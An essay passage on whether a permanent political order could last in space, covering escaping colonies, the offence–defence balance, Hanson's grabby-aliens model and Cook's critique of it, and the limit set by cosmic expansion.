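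The monopoly would therefore have to prevent every unauthorized launch, which means controlling large power sources, launchers and any independent industry in space. If groups escaped at an average rate of one per thousand years, it would have only a 37% chance of keeping everyone in for a millennium. This risk is a reason to settle early. A government that sent its own probes to every reachable star first would leave later fugitives with nowhere empty to go, though it would then have to trust its own colonies.

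How much an escape would matter depends on the offence–defence balance. If taking a defended star is nearly impossible, neither the fugitives nor the home government could conquer the other. The order at home could last, but its government would be one power among several. If attack is easy, a single escape could end the order at home.

### The last outside competitor

No government can control whether or when aliens set out into space. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider aliens the most likely threat to an otherwise permanent order in space, because they could already be stronger at first contact. MacAskill estimates a chance of around 50% that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos if all life on Earth died out.

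The best-known estimate of when alien civilisations might arrive starts from the fact that some stars will shine for trillions of years, so if advanced life could appear at any time, humanity is surprisingly early. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) explain this by proposing that advanced life has a deadline. "Grabby" civilisations expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they take, and no new civilisation can arise inside it. Civilisations must therefore evolve before grabby ones fill the space.

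*A simple model of grabby aliens* (Hanson 2021) uses three parameters: how steeply the chance of advanced life rises with time, how often grabby civilisations arise, and how fast they expand. Hanson and colleagues estimate the first from the history of life on Earth, the second from the date of our own appearance, and the third from the fact that we see no aliens. The third estimate uses the same arithmetic as the warning times above. If a civilisation a billion light-years away spreads at 90% of light speed, it arrives only 111 million years after its first light does. Few observers live in the short interval when they could see it coming, so most should expect an empty sky. Hanson and colleagues suggest that such civilisations already control about 40% of the universe, and they expect that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

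Tristan Cook rebuilt the model in 2022 and found that contact is probably billions of years away. His results depend heavily on how one should reason from the fact of one's own existence, which philosophers disagree about. He also challenged part of the argument from earliness, which Hanson defended in Overcoming Bias' *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*. Both estimates rest on a sample of one inhabited planet. They would also be misleading if expansion were hard to see, and *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that an empty sky does not rule out machines spreading quietly. Wiblin takes some comfort from Earth's survival, since a hostile civilisation with a galaxy's energy could have destroyed it long ago.

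Outsiders arriving after a billion years would still end a world state that had stopped all technical progress and stayed on Earth. Like Tokugawa Japan, it would be undisturbed until foreign ships came, and poorly armed to face them. An order that had already settled its own galaxies might meet the outsiders at a defended border.

If the expansion of space keeps accelerating as it does now, in about 150 billion years nothing will be able to travel between our own small group of galaxies and any galaxy beyond it, so a political order here would no longer face rivals from outside the group. To have a 90% chance of lasting until then, the order would need an average risk of collapse of about 1 in 1.4 trillion a year. It would still share the group with anyone else who had settled there, since gravity will hold the Milky Way, Andromeda and several dozen smaller galaxies together.
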